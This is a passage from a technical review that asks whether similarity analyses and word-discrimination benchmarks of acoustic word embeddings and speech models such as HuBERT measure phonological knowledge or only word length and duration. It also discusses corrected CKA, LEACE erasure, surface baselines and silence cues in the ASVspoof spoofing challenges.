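| Detect short phoneme sequences | convolutional | 55.2% | 0.043 | 66.9% | 0.080 |
| Detect short phoneme sequences | recurrent | 65.2% | 0.237 | 73.0% | 0.203 |
| Output the phonemes in order | convolutional | 60.2% | 0.127 | 69.2% | 0.150 |
| Output the phonemes in order | recurrent | 69.2% | 0.181 | 79.6% | 0.226 |
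| Contrastive, random negatives | convolutional | 62.1% | 0.126 | 73.1% | 0.176 |
| Contrastive, random negatives | recurrent | 66.8% | 0.148 | 74.8% | 0.153 |
| Contrastive, closest negatives | convolutional | 71.9% | 0.074 | 82.3% | 0.093 |
| Contrastive, closest negatives | recurrent | 75.7% | 0.044 | 84.2% | 0.077 |

Even at the highest value, 0.237, the two rankings agree on only about 62% of pairs, ignoring ties. The encoders that discriminate words best were trained to push away the closest wrong word, and they have some of the lowest values. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that good word discrimination does not guarantee that the distances reflect phonological similarity. They also report that recurrent encoders consistently do better on both tasks, but for phonological similarity the convolutional encoder has the higher $\tau$ in three of the eight comparisons.

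The study does not describe any control for length, although phoneme counts varied widely, with a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 2.2 in German. A model that represented only length would also have a positive $\tau$. For example, both phonological distance and length difference put "category" after "cap" and "dog" for the query "cat". We can't tell whether 0.237 reflects phonemes at all without knowing what $\tau$ such a model would reach on these words. Ranking the test words by length difference alone would give this baseline, using only the existing transcriptions.

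Length could also explain some of the differences between encoders. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the contrastive objective emphasises separating words, so the distances between them reflect their similarity less well. But in the English study by Abdullah and Klakow, the contrastive encoders also had some of the weakest correlations between phoneme count and discriminability. If length affects their distances less, their $\tau$ would be lower even if they represented phonemes just as well as the other encoders. Another possible reason for their lower $\tau$ is that it gives equal weight to every pair of candidates, and most candidates don't resemble the query. A contrastive encoder that places all unrelated words at about a right angle to the query orders them more or less at random, which lowers $\tau$ without harming word discrimination.

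### Comparing two models with each other

RSA can also compare two models if the second list of distances comes from another model instead of a hypothesis. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common version of this. It starts from the embeddings of the same tokens in both models and subtracts each model's average embedding. It then takes the dot products between all pairs of tokens, which form one table of numbers per model. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

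$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,G'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}'^{\,2}}}$$

$G_{ij}$ is the dot product of tokens $i$ and $j$ in one model, and $G'_{ij}$ is their dot product in the other. A score of 1 means the two tables are proportional. Rotating a model's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score, so the dimensions of the two models need not correspond.

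Squaring the dot products gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Suppose that in both models one direction contains length and accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance. The rest of the variance is spread evenly over $k$ other directions, and these have nothing in common between the models. For a large number of tokens,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/k}$$

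With 50 other directions, the score is 0.12 if length accounts for 5% of the variance, 0.38 for 10% and 0.76 for 20%. So two models can appear very similar even when four fifths of what they represent is completely different.

In *How Familiar Does That Sound?*, Abdullah, Zaitova and colleagues (2021) used CKA in a simulation of listeners hearing a foreign language. They trained separate encoders on Czech, Polish, Russian, Bulgarian, Brazilian Portuguese, French and German, using about 32,000 word tokens from 42 speakers per language. They then gave 9,005 to 9,865 test tokens of one language to its own encoder and to one trained on another language, and compared the two sets of embeddings. The CKA score is high if, for example, the Polish encoder arranges Czech words much as the Czech encoder does.

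The scores ranged from 0.622 to 0.748 for the phonologically guided encoders and from 0.649 to 0.763 for the correspondence autoencoders. When Abdullah and colleagues grouped the languages by score, these two objectives gave the same tree, in which the four Slavic languages formed one group. The contrastive encoders scored only 0.170 to 0.269, and their tree placed Portuguese among the Slavic languages. German was the most distant language for all three objectives. When objectives were compared within each language, the average score was 0.721 between the phonologically guided encoder and the correspondence autoencoder, but only 0.239 and 0.230 between each of these and the contrastive encoder.

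Abdullah and colleagues take the similarity between the two decoder-based objectives as a sign that the correspondence autoencoder learns about phonological structure without receiving phonemes. However, both encoders process the same recordings, so if both represent duration, the similarity score will be high whatever else they have learned. The study excluded words with three or fewer phonemes and words longer than 1.1 seconds, but did not otherwise control for length.

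For a given set of test words, every encoder receives the same durations, so the lengths of those words alone can't explain why one foreign encoder scores higher than another. But the words the encoders learned from differ in length between languages. Czech and Polish words both average 6.77 phonemes, and their average durations are 492 and 488 milliseconds. Russian and Bulgarian words have the most phonemes, averaging 7.56 and 7.24. German words have the shortest average duration, 435 milliseconds, well below the next shortest at 488. The two closest Slavic pairs and German's isolation are therefore about what one would expect if the way encoders represent length depended on their training words.

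This match may be a coincidence, since there are only seven languages and related languages are alike in many ways. French and Portuguese also fit less well, because the two decoder-based objectives group them together even though French words have 6.24 phonemes on average and Portuguese words 6.95. Removing the effect of length from the tables of dot products before comparing them would show whether the Slavic group depends on length.

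### Six training runs of the same model

Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data and objective produce different networks. Abdullah and Klakow trained each of their eight English models six times and used CKA to compare all 15 pairs of runs for each model. MAP varied very little across the runs. For the recurrent contrastive encoder, for example, it stayed between 73.9% and 74.5%.

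The arrangement of the words was less stable between runs. The average CKA between runs was 0.61 for the recurrent contrastive encoder and 0.74 for the convolutional one, but above 0.87 for all models trained with a decoder. So two contrastive runs can score the same on the same-different task while arranging the words quite differently.

An analysis of a single contrastive run partly describes the random weights it started from. Abdullah and Klakow give one correlation between phoneme count and discriminability for each model, without the spread over runs. The difference between 0.075 and 0.100 in the two contrastive encoders could easily change or reverse in another run. The values between 0.315 and 0.447 for the decoder-based models are probably more stable, as is the puzzling 0.039 of the convolutional phonologically guided encoder. However, CKA compares the whole arrangement of embeddings,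 not just the part related to length, so runs may agree on length and differ in everything else, or the reverse. Since all 48 networks exist, computing the correlation separately for each run would show how stable it is.

The cross-lingual scores should be read with the same caution. Abdullah and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the seven languages, so a difference such as 0.748 against 0.745 may be no larger than the variation between runs. For contrastive encoders, even two English runs score only 0.61 or 0.74 when compared with each other, so part of the distance between a Polish and a Russian encoder may be unrelated to the languages.

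High agreement doesn't necessarily come from learning either. Untrained encoders had an average CKA of 0.98, higher than any trained model. Abdullah and Klakow argue that the uneven spread of variance over the dimensions cannot explain the consistency between runs, because CKA compares tables of similarities rather than the embeddings, but those tables depend on the spread. By the formula above, two networks get a high score if they share one dominant direction. The untrained encoders, whose variance is the most uneven, may agree because the loudness or duration of the recordings dominates their vectors in every run.

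### Corrections for shared input and for chance

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in image recognition. They made two networks by adding random noise to the weights of a trained one, then compared their first layers. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on similar images. Images that are similar as raw input are also similar in the first layers of almost any network, so even networks with random weights have a high CKA.

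Their remedy is to compute a table $K^0$ of similarities between the inputs themselves and remove it from each network's table $K$ by regression:

$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0$$

The coefficient $\hat{\alpha}$ minimizes the squared remainder. Comparing the remainders lowered the score to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the related ones, which puts them in the expected order.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often each measure distinguished related pairs from random ones in the eight blocks of a network. In the fourth block, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the related pairs, depending on how they made the random networks, while the corrected version identified all of them. In the last two blocks, neither version identified any, so removing the input similarity isn't always enough.

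For spoken words, the table $K^0$ could contain similarities in length, for example the product of two words' deviations from the average phoneme count. Removing these similarities would lower the CKA from 0.76 to about zero in the idealised case of two models that share only length. The method assumes that length affects the similarities linearly, and it would also remove any phonological similarity that correlates with length.

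Other corrections address similarity that arises by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many dimensions and few samples, and proposes a debiased version. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to text representations, or shuffling which items correspond, raised the ordinary score but not the debiased one. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the debiased score is still biased when researchers can record only some of the neurons. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that, under the same limitation, the error of the ordinary estimate need not disappear as the numbers of neurons and stimuli grow together. These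 errors matter more for brain recordings than for speech models, where every dimension is available.

The bias is probably small in the speech studies. If two unrelated models spread their variance evenly over $d$ dimensions, their expected CKA for $n$ tokens is about $d/(n+d)$. The cross-lingual study used 1,024 dimensions and roughly 9,500 tokens, which gives 0.10, or less if the variance is uneven. Chance could account for a noticeable part of the contrastive scores of 0.17 to 0.27, but not for scores above 0.6.

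Gröger and colleagues correct any similarity measure by shuffling the items to set a chance threshold and counting only the part of the score above it. They applied this to the claim that large image and text models are converging on the same representation. The convergence largely disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement, including CKA, but models still tended to agree on which items are each other's nearest neighbours. Comparing neighbours could also suit acoustic embeddings, since the same-different task depends mostly on the closest words. However, the correction would not remove agreement due to length, because shuffling also breaks the correspondence in length.

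A more basic objection is that similar distances need not mean similar computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed the same kind of complex feature seemed less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple ones. The simple features dominated the representations even though the networks also used the complex ones. Length could dominate a speech model's representations in the same way. A high correlation with length difference would then be poor evidence that word discrimination depends on length.

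The opposite error is also possible, since networks that do the same thing can arrange their inputs differently. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs allow many such arrangements, with different tables of similarities. According to *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), which analyses simple linear networks, RSA reliably reflects what a network does only if constraints on the representation leave a single possible table.

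*Contravariance Theory* (2026) partly defends such comparisons, arguing that networks with small solutions to hard tasks share a core part of the arrangement, but that structure irrelevant to the task can dominate the raw comparison, for CKA as well as RSA. If this holds for speech models, the core must be separated from the rest, and the distances alone do not show whether length belongs to the core. For example, moving the embeddings of all long words in one direction would raise the correlation with length difference, but if each word's nearest neighbours were already of similar length, the model would tell words apart about as well as before.

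## Experiments that hold length fixed or remove information

A tester can check whether a model needs word length to tell words apart by choosing wrong candidates that are as long as the query, changing the duration of the recordings, or removing information about word length from the finished vectors.

### Wrong candidates of the same length

In an ordinary same-different test, most wrong candidates differ from the query in length, so a model could use length to place them further away. In a length-matched test, every wrong candidate has as many phonemes as the query. A model that relies on length should score lower on this test, but so should one that uses only phonemes, because words of equal length tend to sound more alike.

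The length-matched test also needs as many wrong candidates as the ordinary one. Removing wrong candidates from a ranking never lowers average precision, because every right candidate keeps its rank or moves up. If a tester only deletes the wrong candidates of other lengths, the score will be at least as high as before, even for a model that depends on length.

In this invented example, the query is a token of "cat". Two other tokens of "cat" lie at distances of 0.10 and 0.25 from it, and each test adds three wrong candidates. The first model uses only phonemes, and a wrong candidate's distance from the query is 0.20 per edit. The second model also uses length, so the distance is 0.15 per edit plus 0.15 per phoneme of difference in length. "Scat" is one edit away and one phoneme longer, so its distance is 0.20 in the first model and 0.30 in the second.

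| Wrong candidates | Edits from "cat" | Average precision, phonemes only | Average precision, phonemes and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant, seven, dog (mixed lengths) | 6, 5, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cut, dog, big (same length) | 1, 3, 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| scat, kitten, candy (other lengths) | 1, 3, 3 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

When the candidates all have the same length, both models rank "cut" between the two tokens of "cat", and average precision falls from 1.00 to 0.83. The score could have fallen because length no longer helped (the cue explanation) or because "cut" sounds more like "cat" than "elephant" does (the ease explanation). Both explanations fit the same drop, but the last row distinguishes them. Its candidates are as many edits from "cat" as those in the row above but differ from "cat" in length, and the score recovers only in the model that uses length.

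A real test would average over thousands of queries and balance the sounds involved as well as the number of edits. Candidates with the same number of phonemes can also differ in duration. A test that matches duration has to match it for the right candidates as well as the wrong ones. If every wrong candidate lasts as long as the query but the other tokens of "cat" do not, using duration pushes a model toward the wrong answers, whereas the test was meant only to remove duration as a cue.

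No published same-different test of acoustic word embeddings seems to use length-matched candidates. The models of Matusevych and colleagues score between 60% and 85% on the ordinary task, depending on the language, and nobody appears to have measured how much these scores depend on length. One of their ABX tests compares words with equal phoneme counts, as when X is "take", A is "cake" and B is "tape". In most of the six languages, X was closer to B, which begins with the same sound. The distances therefore reflect which phonemes differ even when the words have the same number of phonemes, although their durations could still vary.

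### Recordings stretched or compressed in time

The simplest experiment would give every test recording the same duration and repeat the same-different task. A phase vocoder, a program that changes a recording's duration without changing its pitch, can stretch a 400-millisecond "cat" to 500 milliseconds while the phonemes stay the same. If a model uses duration to separate "cat" from "category", its score should fall. If it uses only phonemes, its score should stay the same or even rise, because recordings of the same word would no longer differ in duration.

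If only the query is stretched, a model that relies on duration should place "cat" closer to words that usually last as long as the stretched recording. Damage to the sound from stretching would probably also move it away from other recordings of "cat", but not towards long words in particular.

The vocoder leaves artefacts, which the tester can control for by stretching a recording and then compressing it back to its original duration. The vocoder also stretches all sounds equally, which speakers do not. In English, duration helps to distinguish phonemes; for example, the vowel of "bead" is longer than that of "beat". Stretching also leaves the number of phonemes unchanged, so a model that relied on phoneme count instead of duration would do well on the test.

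No published study appears to have run this test on acoustic word embeddings either. In *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022) examined how stretching affects HuBERT's frame vectors. They sorted the vectors into clusters, replaced each frame with the number of its cluster and dropped consecutive repeats, so that 10 11 11 11 21 became 10 11 21. Ideally, the shortened sequence would be the same at any speed. They then changed the speed of each recording by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and counted the edits needed to turn the old sequence into the new one.

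After stretching the audio, they found 39.6 edits per 100 frames with 50 clusters and 50.6 with 500. Adding noise had less effect (29.7 and 36.5), and shifting the pitch had more (44.3 and 58.9). HuBERT's output is clearly sensitive to speed, but that doesn't necessarily mean it represents duration. Stretching makes the frames fall at slightly different points within each sound, and a vector near the border between two clusters can switch clusters after only a small change. More clusters have more borders, which is consistent with the higher count with 500. *NAST* (2024) reports an edit distance of more than 40% for stretches of less than 10%. If a small stretch changes the sequence about as much as a larger one, cluster borders are a more likely explanation than a representation of duration.

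Gat and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by training a new network to assign the cluster numbers, which lowered the distance to between 26.9 and 36.5. When they trained the encoder too, the sequences became more stable but ABX performance got worse. They point out that putting every frame into one cluster would make the sequence perfectly stable but useless. Stability under stretching therefore does not by itself show that a model represents words well.

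In *SiamCTC*, Eom, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo (2026) train a speech model on two versions of the same recording with different timing. Their training objective aligns the versions flexibly instead of frame by frame, and they report that the model adapts better to different speaking rates. Comparing word discrimination with and without such training would also test for dependence on duration, since a model that relies on duration should do worse after being trained to ignore it.

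The homophone study described earlier, *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, comes closer to a test with equal durations. Tseng and colleagues divided each token into 50 time steps, which are 9.4 milliseconds apart in a 470-millisecond token. They trained a linear classifier to decide which of 35 homophone pairs a token belonged to, such as "wait"/"weight" or "sell"/"cell". It was right in 79.3% of cases, compared with 2.8% when they shuffled the labels. A classifier can therefore identify the pair for most tokens without the number of frames, though traces of duration remain in the rescaled spectrograms.

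In a typical error, the classifier confused "seen" with "sea", "wait" with "way" or "plane" with "planes". In each pair, one word is the other plus a final sound. The missing duration may have made these words harder to tell apart, or they may be hard anyway because they share most of their sounds. Adding duration to the same classifier's input would show which.

### Residualisation and LEACE

The tester can also leave the recordings alone and remove length from the vectors. Residualisation does this by regression. It predicts each vector from the length of the token and keeps only what the regression does not explain:

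$$x' = x - \hat{b}\,(z-\bar{z}), \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})\,x_i}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2+\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of a token, $z$ is its duration or phoneme count, $\bar{z}$ is the average length, and $\hat{b}$ is the estimated change in the embedding per unit of length. The constant $\alpha$ makes this a ridge regression, which shrinks the prediction slightly so that a few unusual tokens do not determine it. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary regression.

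A straight line may not fit, because a model may represent length nonlinearly, for example as a logarithm. For phoneme count, the tester can avoid this problem by treating each count as a separate category. If the vectors have been centred, the ridge prediction for a category of $n$ tokens is the category's average vector multiplied by $n/(n+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, subtracting the prediction removes 99% of the average in a category of 100 tokens but only half in a category with one token.

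Belrose and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure in *LEACE* (2023). It removes a property so that no linear predictor can do better than one that always gives the same answer. They prove that this is the case exactly when no component of the vector has any covariance with the property. For categories, this means that every category has the same average vector. For a number such as duration, the guarantee applies to regression with squared error. The formula is

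$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x])$$

and it works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector $\mathbb{E}[x]$.
2. Whiten the result with the matrix $W$, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions correlate.
3. Use the projection $P$ to pick out the part that lies along the directions correlated with the property.
4. Undo the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtract this part from the original vector.

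Duration is a single number, so LEACE removes only one direction to erase it, even from a vector of 512 numbers. To erase phoneme counts from two to eight, treated as seven categories, LEACE removes at most six directions.

An example by Belrose and colleagues shows the advantage of whitening. Suppose a property of the sound and the length are each either 1 or −1. The first number in a vector is the property, and the second is the property plus the length. The four possible vectors are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Setting the second number to zero removes length, but changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers and replaces the second with a copy of the first. This gives (1, 1) twice and (−1, −1) twice, which also removes length, but changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1.

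Ordinary residualisation makes the smallest possible change that removes all covariance with length, but it requires the length of every token, including those in the test set. LEACE requires lengths only to find the directions to remove, and can then be applied to new tokens whose lengths are unknown.

After the removal, the tester repeats the same-different task. A lower score suggests that the model used length, but almost any change to the vectors can lower the score. Belrose and colleagues therefore also remove random directions. When they erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. A cruder method of removing parts of speech raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model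 depends on them.

For acoustic word embeddings, removing a random direction may be too weak a control. In a 512-dimensional space, a random direction contains on average 0.2% of the total variance. The vectors of Abdullah and Klakow vary mostly along a few directions, so a direction for length might contain far more. A fairer control would remove a direction that has as much variance as the length direction but is unrelated to length.

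Deleting the directions that a probe uses can leave the same information elsewhere in the vector. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares ways of finding the directions for a property. In the text model BERT, the directions used by an ordinary classifier predicted gender and profession as well as the whole vector did, but much of this information was also available outside them. LEACE, one of these methods, left almost none outside the directions it found. In the speech model HuBERT, however, some information about phones and speakers was still readable after LEACE when tested on data not used to find the directions. LEACE was also the better of the two methods tested for finding HuBERT's circular trace of word timing. Experiments that remove length therefore need separate tokens for finding the directions, training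 a probe on the remainder, and testing that probe.

Length can still affect a ranking even after complete linear removal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows this for a measure of how often members of one group score higher than members of another. Suppose all short words have the value 0 in some direction after removal, while three quarters of the long words have the value 1 and the rest have −3. Both groups average zero, but a random long word still has a higher value than a short one 75% of the time. Average precision also depends on rankings, so an unchanged score after LEACE would not prove that the model does not use length.

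### Information that goes with length

Removing length also removes legitimate information, which is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a vector counts how often each of 40 phonemes occurs in a word. The 40 numbers then add up to the word's phoneme count, even though the model has no separate signal for length. If phonemes occur independently and equally often, removing the phoneme count changes the distances between words as follows.

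| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cut | 2 | 2 |
| cat, cats | 1 | 0.975 |
| cat, category | 5 | 4.375 |

Removing length information moves words of different lengths closer together, although only their phonemes had set them apart. "Cats" is longer than "cat" because it has an "s", so removing the length difference also removes some of the evidence for the "s". The effect is small in this example, but real embeddings may encode more of their phonological information in directions that correlate with length, such as those for common endings like "-ing". The same-different score could then fall even in a model that relies only on phonemes.

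*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that removes a property while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task labels. Using words as the labels would protect the information that identifies words, but it would also preserve phoneme count. Every word has only one phoneme count, so if the average vector of each word stays the same, the average of all three-phoneme words and the average of all eight-phoneme words stay the same too. The phoneme count is then as readable as before. Removing it completely would damage the information that identifies words.

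Other properties are easier to separate. Liu, Tang and Goldwater, in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023), found that the directions encoding speakers and phones are nearly at right angles, so removing speaker information should do little harm to phone information. Naowarat and colleagues found a similar separation in HuBERT, but note that two properties cannot be separated when they are fundamentally entangled. Phonemes and phoneme count are an extreme case, since the phonemes fully determine the count.

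The tester could avoid the problem by using duration, which varies between tokens of the same word. They could find the direction that separates slow from fast tokens of each word and remove it from all the vectors. Because the compared tokens have the same dictionary phonemes, this direction should contain less phonological information than one that separates long words from short ones. It would still include pronunciation changes that come with speaking rate, and the result would apply only to duration.

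Of the published experiments, the homophone study by Tseng and colleagues comes closest to removing length and testing again, and it also keeps the phonemes constant. They used partial least squares to repeatedly find the combination of values most strongly related to duration and remove it. A regression on the spectrograms explained 52.9% of the variance in duration before the removal and 13.0% after. With 50 predictors and 400 tokens per pair, random numbers would explain about 50/399, or 12.5%, so almost no linear information about duration remained.

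They then trained a classifier to tell the two words of each pair apart, where guessing gives 50%. Removing duration lowered its accuracy to 62.5%, which Tseng and colleagues describe as a relatively small decrease. With only duration, accuracy was 58.1%. Duration therefore helped, but the classifier did better with other differences in pronunciation than with duration alone. The result may not carry over to the same-different task. Homophones have the same phonemes, so duration could matter more than usual, but they also differ far less in duration than "cat" and "category" do.

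### Removing phonemes and testing for words

In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar removed phoneme information, rather than length information, from the frame vectors of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and then retested them. They wanted to know whether the vectors contain anything about a word beyond its local sounds.

They used English audiobooks in which every frame was labelled with its phoneme and word. A linear probe identified the word, out of 8,217, from a single frame rather than an average over the word. They used a classifier rather than a cosine-distance comparison like that of Choi and colleagues (2024), because irrelevant dimensions can obscure information in cosine distances. Before training the probe, they used ridge regression to remove information about the current phoneme, the phoneme and its left or right neighbour (a diphone), or the phoneme and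 both neighbours (a triphone). In "cat", for example, the triphone centred on the "a" covers the whole word.

With the original vectors, accuracy rose to somewhat over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing single phonemes did not change this pattern, and removing diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the earlier layers. Removing triphones lowered it substantially in most layers. In the four best layers the results were mixed, with a clear drop for words of three to six phonemes. Even there, accuracy stayed well above the 50.3% from always choosing the most common word for a given triphone. The vectors therefore contain information about the word beyond the current sound and its two neighbours.

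Huo and Dunbar also calculated the accuracy of always guessing the most common word with a given phoneme count. The guess would be right for 14.9% of frames with three-phoneme words, 0.4% with four, 0.1% with five and far less than 0.1% with six. Phoneme count alone is therefore far from enough to identify a word.

Length could still help in combination with other information. If a word starts like "cat" and has three phonemes, few candidates remain. Huo and Dunbar do not give a baseline that combines the triphone with the phoneme count, so length could account for some of the accuracy above 50.3%. The length-only baseline also measures how often length identifies the right word among thousands, whereas in the same-different task length could help just by ruling out wrong candidates.

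To check the removal, they trained a second probe to identify the phonemes. The table gives its accuracy in percent for some layers. Layer 0 is the last convolutional layer before the numbered ones.

| Model | Vectors | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | original | 46 | 70 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| HuBERT | phonemes removed | 78 | 48 | 27 | 28 | 36 |
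| HuBERT | phonemes removed, no standardisation | 100 | 97 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | original | 51 | 72 | 84 | 85 | 74 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | phonemes removed | 35 | 32 | 27 | 28 | 51 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | phonemes removed, no standardisation | 100 | 89 | 53 | 66 | 99 |

Standardisation gives every dimension a mean of zero and a variance of one before the regression. Without it, the removal was much less effective and in several layers made the phonemes easier to identify. Huo and Dunbar suspect that the vectors of different phonemes are distributed differently around their averages, and that the probe can use this difference. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues implies that such differences could not help an ordinary linear classifier if the averages were exactly equal, so the averages probably still differed.

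Residualisation can add information because it subtracts a different vector for each label. If the true average of a phoneme in some dimension is 0.30 but the regression estimates 0.20, every frame of that phoneme keeps an extra 0.10. If that dimension otherwise hardly varies, this offset is enough to identify the phoneme. An experiment that removes phoneme count could add information in the same way, so it would need a similar check.

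Even with standardisation, the phoneme probe was at least 27% accurate in most layers, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common phoneme. Huo and Dunbar trace this to their decision to leave out of the regression every frame whose phoneme, diphone or triphone contained the whole word, which they made to avoid removing words along with sounds. Without this exclusion, the probe's accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10. But when they included whole words in the diphone and triphone regressions, word accuracy dropped substantially for words of up to two and three phonemes, respectively. Similarly, removing length more completely also removes more information about the word.

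They argue that the remaining phoneme information does not explain the word results, because after removal, accuracy on phonemes was nearly the same across the middle layers while accuracy on words varied considerably. They acknowledge that longer phoneme sequences could play a part. They stopped at triphones because regressions on longer sequences would be unreliable, and a model could draw on more distant sounds without representing the word as a unit. The experiment does not show what information about a word the vectors contain, such as its meaning or grammar. The method also needs recordings with phoneme labels.

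In a second experiment, Huo and Dunbar used vectors from HuBERT's ninth layer to divide speech into words and cluster them without labels. They scored the clusters by the average edit distance between tokens in the same cluster, divided by the length of the longer token. With one group of settings, removing phoneme information improved this score from 0.508 to 0.463, while removing triphone information worsened it to 0.556. Similarly, removing duration from acoustic word embeddings would raise the same-different score if duration mainly separates slow from fast tokens of the same word.

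## Benchmarks that a surface property can solve

A benchmark score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that it exceeds what a predictor without that ability can score. If a program that receives only durations gets 90% of a word test right, a speech model's 95% is weak evidence that the model registers phonemes. Measuring this baseline requires the test data but no speech model.

### Building a surface baseline

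The tester gives a predictor one property of each recording and has it do the model's task, with the same test items and scoring. The property can be duration or phoneme count in a word test, the amount of silence in a test for synthetic speech, or the sentence's list of words in a test of meaning. If the task involves training, the predictor must be trained on the same data as the model. The same-different task needs no training, since the tester can rank the pairs by their difference in length.

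How far length alone gets depends on the test. Take the invented vocabulary used earlier to compare a length reader with a phoneme reader, where words have between two and eight phonemes. Two randomly chosen tokens have the same phoneme count with probability

$$0.10^2+0.20^2+0.25^2+0.20^2+0.12^2+0.08^2+0.05^2 \approx 0.176$$

Suppose that 0.56% of all pairs in a same-different test are the same word, which is the chance level in *GSLM2*. Ranking pairs by difference in phoneme count puts all the same-word pairs at the top, tied with every other pair of equal length. The tied pairs make up 17.6% of all pairs, so precision among them is 0.0056/0.176, or 3.2%. With ties in random order, the average precision is also about 3.2%. Phoneme count alone therefore beats chance but is far from solving the test.

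An ABX task with random words is much easier for the same predictor. X and A are the same word, so they have the same number of phonemes. B has a different number in 82.4% of the triplets, and the predictor gets all of these right. It has to guess on the other 17.6%, so its overall error rate is 8.8%, compared with 50% for guessing every time. The autoencoder tested by Algayres and colleagues has an ABX error of 4.6%, which looks less impressive against 8.8% than against 50%, although word lengths in their test may be distributed differently.

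These figures are for a predictor that knows the exact phoneme count. A predictor that used durations would do worse.

The tester can report the margin in percentage points or as the share of the baseline's errors that the model avoids. In this invented example, a model has to decide which of two words a recording contains.

| Test | Duration alone | Model | Margin | Baseline errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
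| "cat" or "category" | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |
| "cat" or "cut" | 50% | 85% | 35 points | 70% |

The 85% result is better evidence than the 95% result that the model registers phonemes. But the small margin in the test with "category" does not show that the model uses duration, since the model could also reach 95% using phonemes alone.

Individual errors are more informative. Suppose the test with "category" has 200 recordings, and duration gives the wrong answer for 20 of them, mostly slow tokens of "cat" and fast tokens of "category". Suppose also that the model makes 10 errors, 9 of them among those 20. Its accuracy is then 55% on the 20 recordings and over 99% on the rest, which suggests that it relies on duration. A model that did not use duration should make only about one of its 10 errors on the 20 recordings, unless unusually slow or fast recordings are also harder for other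 reasons.

### Silence in the detection of synthetic speech

ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for detecting faked speech, is the clearest case of a speech benchmark that a length property can solve much of. In the 2019 edition, genuine recordings begin and end with more silence than most fakes. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the duration of the silence at the start of each recording. It reached an equal error rate of 15.1%, meaning that at one threshold it rejected 15.1% of genuine recordings and accepted 15.1% of fakes. Guessing gives 50%.

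Engineers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech systems, so the systems produce speech without it. The difference in silence between real and fake speech therefore has little to do with how natural the fakes sound.

Müller and colleagues also trained three larger networks on the sound itself, with and without the silence at both ends.

| Network | Error, original recordings | Error, silence trimmed |
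|---|---|---|
| Residual convolutional | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| Recurrent | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without silence, all three did worse than the small network had done when given only the duration of the silence. When Müller and colleagues trimmed only the test recordings, a recurrent network's error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Trimming removes both the duration of the silence and its content, such as faint background noise, so it can't separate their effects.

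The trimmed networks still did well on the development data, with errors between 0.7% and 8.8%. The fakes in that data come from the same synthesis methods as the training data, whereas most fakes in the final test come from other methods. Silence seems to have helped mainly with unfamiliar fakes. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) similarly reports that retraining detectors on speech without silence greatly reduced their errors on the development data, but that they still had difficulty with unfamiliar fakes.

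The small network's error was 31.1% on the development data but 15.1% on the final test, which contains more fakes with telltale silence. Comparing a detector's error on the final test with the network's error on the development data would therefore have made the detector look much better than it was.

The replayed recordings in the same edition had this problem too. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) had already warned that detectors trained on them could exploit silence as a trivial cue.

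#### The 2021 edition

For the next edition, the organisers secretly added test recordings from which a program had removed all stretches without speech. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the ten best systems did substantially worse on these recordings, especially when the fakes came from text-to-speech systems. Voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording, preserves the original silence, so silence is less useful for detecting its output.

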